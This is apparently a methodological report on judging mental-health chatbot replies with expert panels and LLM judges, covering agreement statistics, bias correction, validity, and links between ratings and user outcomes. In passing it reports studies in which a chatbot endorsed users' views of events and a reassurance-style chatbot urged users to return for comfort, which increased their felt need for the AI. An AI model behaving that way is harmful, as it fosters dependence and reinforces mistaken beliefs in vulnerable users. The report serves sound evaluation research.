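Across the 21 scales, the correlation between the two kinds of agreement was 0.67. Experts and Gemini both did well at rating visible behaviour, such as asking questions or giving advice, but less well at rating whether a reply showed understanding.

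A correlation of 0.67 means that expert agreement accounts for a little under half of the variation in Gemini's agreement with the experts. Some of that link is automatic, because when experts disagree, their median is noisier and even a perfect judge would match it less often. The link also has exceptions. Gemini did poorly on the scale for dismissing someone's emotions, one of the few that measured harmful behaviour, although the experts agreed moderately well on it. High expert agreement is therefore a reason to try an automated judge on a scale, but the judge still needs to be checked on each scale separately.

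Kumar and colleagues also warn against F1, a popular accuracy score that combines the share of a judge's flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. To calculate F1 from a rating scale, researchers have to split the scale into "yes" and "no". One of the frameworks used seven-point scales, and some choice of split gave an F1 of 100% for every scale, even though the kappas were mostly moderate.

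### When the reference is an average

Across all the scales, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median score. The two figures are not comparable, because Gemini was compared with a combined score, which contains less error than the individual scores used to compare experts with each other. Gemini's higher kappa therefore doesn't show that it was slightly better than an expert.

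In an invented example, three clinicians and an LLM judge decide whether each reply is safe, and each of the four is right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

- Two clinicians agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree on 68% of replies.
- The majority of the three clinicians is right 89.6% of the time.
- The judge agrees with the majority when both are right (0.8 × 0.896 = 71.7%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.104 = 2.1%), so they agree on about 74% of replies.

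The judge is as accurate as each clinician, but its 74% agreement with the majority looks better than the clinicians' 68%. A less accurate judge, right only 73% of the time, would agree with the majority on 68% of replies and so appear to match the clinicians.

The simplest remedy is to compare the judge with one clinician at a time. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o's alpha with the consensus was 0.81, higher than the clinicians' 0.77 with each other. But GPT-4o disagreed with individual clinicians on 232 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, and the clinicians disagreed with each other on 229 of 1,350. GPT-4o therefore agreed with a clinician about as often as another clinician did, which is a good result but no better than human performance.

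When a study reports only the comparison with an average, readers can estimate what an equally reliable judge would have scored. If two experts correlate at r and everyone's errors are independent, a judge as reliable as one expert should correlate with the experts' mean at

expected agreement = r / √((1 + r) / 2)

In *What Users Cannot See*, two clinically trained annotators and two LLM judges rated how far 60 replies soothed the user, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the user's own view of events. The paper warns that agreement with the experts' mean does not show that the judges outperformed the experts. The third column below is approximate because it treats the study's weighted kappas as correlations.

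| | Between the two experts | Expected for an equally reliable judge | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

On reframing, Qwen scored 0.71, above the experts' 0.69 but below the 0.75 expected of another expert. On soothing, both judges scored well below what would be expected of another expert. On endorsing, both scored above it, so averaging alone can't explain their scores. They may have been more consistent than the experts, but the 95% interval for the experts' 0.40 on endorsing runs from 0.04 to 0.64. If the true figure were 0.60, an equally reliable judge would be expected to score 0.67, slightly more than either judge did.

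A similar calculation for the median of three experts gives about 0.66 for the empathy study. Gemini's figure was 0.60, so it seems to have been a little less reliable than a single expert.

Even when a judge is compared with an individual rater, shared habits can raise their agreement without making the judge or the rater more accurate. In *PsychAgent*, the two students had a weighted kappa of 0.675 with each other, while Gemini 3 reached 0.770 with one and 0.877 with the other. If all three raters were measuring the same quality with independent errors, the square of Gemini's correlation with that quality would be 0.770 × 0.877 / 0.675, or 1.00. That would mean Gemini made no errors, which is hard to believe. More likely, Gemini and at least one student shared some habits, such as how strictly they followed the instruction to give a 3 when evidence was thin.

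### Tests for replacing a rater

A direct test is to add the judge to the panel and see whether agreement falls. When Bentley and colleagues treated GPT-4o as a fourth rater of each conversation, alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.76. But half of the pairs of raters are still pairs of clinicians, so this test makes a poor judge look better than it is.

The alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed in 2025, is stricter. It works as follows:

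1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or the missing expert is closer to the remaining experts. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge does at least as well as the missing expert, after allowing it a margin because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat for every expert. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The judge and the missing expert are compared with the same reference, so neither benefits from averaging. The test suits small panels because it needs only three experts, but it can be too easy when experts disagree. Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists gave average scores of 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13 for boundaries. Going by those averages, a judge that gave every reply a 3 would be closer to the combined average of any two psychiatrists than the third was, so it might well pass without assessing the replies.

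Researchers can guard against this by also checking that the judge separates replies the panel considers clearly good from those it considers clearly bad. They should run the final test on expert scores they have not used before, because if they keep rewriting the instructions until the judge matches 100 expert scores, its agreement on those 100 will be higher than on new replies.

### Correcting a judge's average

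A biased judge can still be useful if researchers want an average and have some expert scores to correct it with. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by adding the average error in the expert sample to the judge's average:

corrected average = judge's average on N replies + average of (expert score − judge score) on n other replies

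Suppose a judge gives 2,000 replies an average score of 4.3. Experts give another 100 replies, chosen at random from the same source, an average of 3.0. The judge gives those same 100 an average of 4.2. The judge's scores are therefore 1.2 points too high on average, so the corrected average for the 2,000 replies is 4.3 − 1.2, or 3.1.

The variance of this estimate has two parts:

variance = variance of judge scores / N + variance of (expert score − judge score) / n

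A constant bias, however large, adds nothing to the variance, because the correction removes it. What matters is whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the experts'. A later version of the method gives the judge less weight when they don't. If expert and judge scores both have a variance of 1, the standard errors are:

| Correlation between judge and experts | 100 expert scores alone | Basic correction | Weighted correction |
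|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.092 |
| 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.081 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.048 |

When the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the experts' scores, the basic correction is worse than ignoring the judge. At 0.6, the weighted version makes 100 expert scores as informative as about 152, which is a worthwhile gain but much smaller than 2,000 extra judge scores might suggest. At 0.9, it makes them as informative as about 437.

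Unreliable expert scores limit the gain even if the judge is perfect. If one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.27, a judge whose errors are independent of the expert's can correlate with those scores at no more than √0.27, or 0.52. The 100 scores would then be worth at most about 135. Averaging five experts' scores per reply raises the limit to 0.81 but requires five times as many ratings for each reply.

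The corrected average also depends on the expert panel's standards, so it will be too low if the panel is severe. The judge's scores cannot make up for having only a few raters, because they act like extra prompts rather than extra raters.

Experts need to rate a sample from each chatbot, because an automated judge's error can differ between chatbots. In the Japanese study, Fable 5 overrated GPT-4 Turbo with minimal instructions by 2.05 points and GPT-4 Turbo with the structured procedure by 0.75. Subtracting the judge's average error of 1.37 from both scores would leave them in the wrong order.

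Rare failures are the hardest to correct for. Suppose a judge always misses a dangerous kind of reply that occurs once in 1,000 replies. A random sample of 100 replies has about a 90% chance of containing none of that kind. The experts would then find nothing to correct, and the estimated rate would stay at zero.

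## Agreement among experts and benefit to users

Correcting an LLM judge brings its scores closer to the experts' scores. No agreement coefficient measures whether the replies that experts rate highly also help the people who receive them, which is a question of validity. If a panel rated replies by word count, careful raters would agree perfectly (ICC = 1.00), but the longest reply would not necessarily be the most helpful.

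### How unreliable ratings hide a real effect

Reliability still matters, because it limits how well scores can predict anything. Noise in the ratings weakens their correlation with users' outcomes, and so does noise in the measure of outcomes. Statisticians call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcome measure)

Suppose better conversations help users, the true correlation between a conversation's quality and the user's improvement is 0.30, and the measure of improvement has a reliability of 0.85. If one clinician rates each conversation, and those ratings have a reliability of 0.27, the observed correlation will be about 0.30 × √(0.27 × 0.85), or 0.14.

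| Ratings of each conversation | Reliability | Observed correlation | Users needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.28 | 100 |
| Average of five clinicians | 0.65 | 0.22 | 160 |
| One clinician | 0.27 | 0.14 | 380 |
| Average of five, as reliable as Tan and colleagues' psychologists | 0.11 | 0.09 | Over 900 |

With ratings as unreliable as those in the last row, a study that followed 200 users would probably find no significant link between ratings and improvement, even though the link exists.

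### Reliable scores can still be wrong

High reliability removes one obstacle to valid scores but doesn't make them valid, because raters can share a mistake or the rubric can measure the wrong things. The VERA-MH clinicians mostly agreed on whether a chatbot had asked about suicidal thoughts, but their agreement is not evidence that asking made users safer; that evidence has to come from other research.

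Making a rubric more concrete can improve its reliability but reduce its validity. Raters will agree more easily on whether a reply includes a crisis line number than on whether a frightened person would call it. If the rubric checks only whether the number is included, a chatbot can score well by adding it to every reply.

### What raters of a transcript cannot see

A clinician who rates the invented reply doesn't know whether the user has attempted suicide before, already has a therapist, or closed the app without reading to the end. Jafari and colleagues note that clinicians usually draw on a patient's body language and long-term history, neither of which appears in an isolated text. Prediction is hard even with more information, and they cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance.

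Knowing more about the user can change a score considerably. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and personal finance. An LLM judge scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for users described in profiles written by professionals. The replies scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user, but the same replies scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, such as people with a low income, a chronic illness and little support.

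The chatbots did not have the profiles when they answered, but adding up to five personal details to the questions did not fully close the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the researchers did not validate the judge against human experts, and a judge may become too cautious after reading about someone's vulnerability. The topics also did not include counselling. Still, a panel that rates replies without a user profile is implicitly rating them for an average person.

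Raters also can't see what happens after the conversation. Wang (2026), in *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, randomly assigned 380 adults in China to one of two versions of a chatbot. Each person recalled a recent upsetting event and had a three-turn conversation about it. One version acknowledged the person's feelings, suggested another way to see the event and helped them choose a step to take. The other repeatedly reassured the person and encouraged them to come back for comfort. People in a pilot study had found the two versions comparable in general quality.

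Both versions made people feel better, with no significant difference between them. The participants then read about a new setback and had to cope with it without AI. Those who had used the first version recovered more, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale of negative feelings. Those who had received reassurance felt a greater need for the AI, by 1.01 points on a similar scale, which is less surprising because the chatbot had told them to return. The difference in recovery is small and comes from a single session, but a panel that scored only warmth and immediate comfort would have missed it.

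Longer use may also bring less benefit than the first conversation suggests. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people felt more positive right after talking to an AI that sought a relationship with them than after talking to one that avoided it. The difference was about 2.5 percentage points and shrank with repeated conversations. Psychosocial health did not improve.

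Neither experiment measured whether a soothing reply led anyone to put off treatment. Delay is already common, and Jafari and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 years between first symptoms and treatment. Depending on the user, the same comforting reply could lengthen the delay by making distress easier to bear, or shorten it by persuading them to book an appointment. To find out, researchers would have to contact users months later or check their health records.

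### Do ratings of human therapists predict outcomes?

Psychotherapy researchers have tested whether observers' ratings predict patients' outcomes. Trained observers watch, listen to or read therapy sessions and rate the therapist's adherence (how far the therapist uses the methods the treatment prescribes) and competence (how skilfully the therapist uses them).

Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, combined 36 studies and found that patient outcome had an average correlation of 0.02 with therapist adherence and 0.07 with therapist competence, neither significantly different from zero. The link with competence was stronger in studies of depression and in studies that did not adjust for the quality of the therapist-patient relationship.

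Later meta-analyses found somewhat more. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) covered therapy for children and adolescents. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) is the largest update for adults, with 62 studies. It also summarises a 2014 meta-analysis of seven CBT studies by Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues.

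| Meta-analysis | Adherence and outcome | Competence and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, adults | 0.02, not significant | 0.07, not significant |
| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues, CBT | Not significant | 0.24 (0.38 for depression) |
| Collyer and colleagues, children and adolescents | 0.10 | Not significant |
| Power and colleagues, studies that ignored differences between therapists | 0.06, not significant | 0.17 |
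| Power and colleagues, studies that allowed for them | 0.04, not significant | 0.03, not significant |

A correlation of 0.17 means that competence ratings account for about 3% of the variation in outcomes. The last row separates observer-rated skill from other reasons some therapists get better results than others. Its competence figure comes from only seven studies, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.21, so it doesn't rule out a correlation of 0.17. Power and colleagues also found correlations of 0.15 and 0.23 for "integrity", which roughly combines adherence and competence. However, each figure rests on three studies, and researchers define the term inconsistently.

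Unreliable measurement explains part of the weakness. *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version of the Cognitive Therapy Adherence*, for example, reports no link between competence and outcome and gives the uncertain reliability of its ratings as a possible reason. But if the ratings behind the 0.17 had a reliability of 0.70 and the outcome measures 0.85, correcting for both would raise the correlation only to 0.22. A restricted range of competence probably matters too, because many of the studies were clinical trials, which train and supervise therapists to work to a similar standard.

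Some of the positive results may also be misleading, because a patient who is getting better is easier to treat skilfully. When a study had rated competence several times, Power and colleagues used the rating closest to the end of therapy, by which point the patient's improvement could have influenced it.

Individual studies can look much more encouraging. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012), five trained raters scored two videotaped sessions per patient on a scale designed for that treatment. The competence scores significantly predicted patients' outcomes, which other assessors rated. A scale written for one treatment of one disorder may be better than a general one at capturing what matters.

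Ratings may also be better at identifying extremes than at ranking those in between. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and colleagues that found no steady relationship between competence and outcome, but the most competent tenth of therapists had the best results and the least competent tenth had the worst.

#### Ratings of replies to standard prompts

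Real patients affect how therapists behave, so a low rating may reflect a difficult session. Researchers can avoid this by giving every therapist the same prompts, much as they do with chatbots. In *Therapist effects* (2009), observers rated the interpersonal skills of 25 therapists from their responses to videos of difficult moments in therapy. The therapists also saw 1,141 clients at a university counselling centre. The ratings helped explain why some therapists' clients improved more than others', while a questionnaire about the therapists' social skills did not.

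A randomised trial, *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status*, selected therapists partly by their scores on this kind of task. Clients of the high scorers improved more, and professional training made a negligible difference. The trial was small, with 23 therapists and 65 clients, of whom 20 received no treatment.

This is the best support for the idea that ratings of isolated replies can predict benefit. The raters are also reliable. *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)* cites a meta-analysis in which the ICC was usually between 0.80 and 0.95. *Automatic rating of therapist facilitative interpersonal skills in text* describes a text-message version in which therapists answer eight standard messages and observers score the answers on eight skills. This version could be given to chatbots almost unchanged. However,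 a therapist who handles a hard moment well on video probably has other strengths that help clients, such as good timing and memory for what they said last month, while a chatbot can write an excellent reply without any of them.

#### Which qualities predict improvement

The qualities that panels prefer to rate may not predict whether clients improve. Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, used software to rate 2,974 sessions between 48 therapists and 610 clients. Clients improved more with therapists who asked more open questions and more often reflected back what clients had said. Empathy ratings were not significantly linked to improvement.

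This result doesn't show that empathy is useless. The software gave each session a single empathy score, which was within one point of a human rater's score 85% of the time, but a one-point margin is lenient on a five-point scale. Four of the researchers also held shares in a company that develops such software. But empathy is one of the most common scales in studies of AI counselling, and this study gives no reason to treat a high empathy score as evidence that users benefit.

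### Users and experts

Users know their own circumstances, so researchers could ask them instead of clinicians. *What Users Cannot See* tested whether ordinary people notice the same things as experts. GPT-5.6 answered 30 Reddit posts three times each, once with no special instructions, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Ninety-four US adults each read one post with its three answers and filled in a simplified version of the experts' rubric. About three people rated each answer, and the researchers compared their majority vote with the ratings of the two clinically trained annotators on 60 of the answers.

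| | Lay majority noticed it when both experts did | Lay majority found none when both experts found none |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing the user's view | 60% | 86% |

The 60% is 18 of 30 instances, with a 95% interval from 42% to 75%. Lay raters also gave the friend and therapist versions almost the same score for helpfulness, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. But in the full set of nearly 9,000 answers, LLM judges rated the friend version as endorsing the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often. Such agreement can feel supportive while strengthening a user's mistaken belief that everyone is against them.

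Some of the misses were probably noise, because lay raters hardly agreed about endorsement (ICC = 0.08) and three raters are too few to average that out. The experts' ratings are also an unreliable standard here, with a kappa of only 0.40. Endorsement can also be the right response to someone who has been treated unfairly. The study did not measure how the answers affected readers, so it shows that lay raters and experts notice different things, but not whose scores better predict harm.

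In another study, users and experts mostly agreed. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) took 90 questions from CounselChat, the forum that CounselBench also used, and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The 150 users and 23 licensed therapists each rated the answers to three questions without being told that AI might be involved. Both groups scored the LLMs' answers higher on clarity, support, respect, relevance and overall liking. The therapists also found the LLMs' answers more professionally acceptable.

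The users' results were highly significant, with every p-value below 10⁻⁷. The therapists' results were weaker, and only 3 of their 18 comparisons pass the strict correction for multiple tests that the researchers considered. This may be because the sample was small, with 23 therapists rating one pair of answers per LLM.

Agreement between the two groups doesn't make the ratings valid, because both may like the same superficial qualities. The LLMs' answers were longer and more positive in tone than the therapists'. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly rated answer could still have more therapeutic value. The participants also seem to have wanted something the scales didn't measure. About three-quarters of users said they would rather get help from a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists were "extremely unlikely" to recommend an LLM for the kind of advice given in therapy.

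In both studies, the lay raters judged answers to other people's problems. Unlike a bystander or a clinician, someone who receives a reply can report whether it made them feel understood and what they did next. But people in distress may not recognise that a reply is reinforcing a harmful belief, so asking whether they are satisfied can't replace measuring how they are doing later.

### Linking ratings to outcomes

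Some chatbots have been tested in randomised trials. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes a trial of the chatbot Therabot with 210 participants, in which symptoms of depression and anxiety fell significantly. The paper also cites a review finding that only 16% of LLM-based chatbot interventions had been rigorously tested for clinical efficacy. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial, which randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone.

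Such trials can produce both transcripts and symptom scores, but no published trial appears to have tested whether clinicians' ratings of the transcripts predict changes in symptoms. The experiment on reassurance came close, but its raters coded the conversations only to check that the chatbot had followed its assigned style.

To test whether expert ratings predict benefit to users, a panel could rate an early conversation from each participant in a trial, without knowing how that person fared. Early conversations are best because later ones may already reflect improvement. The analysis should also allow for how unwell participants were at the start. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the same therapist tended to get lower empathy ratings with more distressed clients, so the ratings partly reflected the client.

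Several raters per conversation are worth paying for here, unlike in a comparison of chatbots with free prompts. In the earlier example, researchers needed either 380 users with one rating each or 160 users with five. At $25 per rating (15 minutes at $100 an hour), the ratings would cost $9,500 or $20,000, respectively. The second design costs $10,500 more in ratings but needs 220 fewer users, so it is cheaper overall if recruiting and following each user costs more than about $48.

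A stronger test is to randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot that a panel has scored differently, and see whether users of the higher-scoring version do better. Random assignment addresses the problem that different users draw out different replies, but the trial needs many people. With about 62 people per group, as in Kuta and colleagues' trial before any dropouts, a trial has 80% power to detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation with the same power takes about 390 people per group. Each trial also compares only one pair of versions, so researchers would need several trials to learn whether panel scores predict benefit in general.

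Even large trials will include few suicide attempts or psychotic episodes. To study these, researchers could take conversations that preceded a known incident, mix them with conversations from similar users who came to no harm, and ask clinicians to rate them all without knowing which are which. If the ratings don't differ between the two groups, a good safety score from the same panel offers little reassurance about such incidents.
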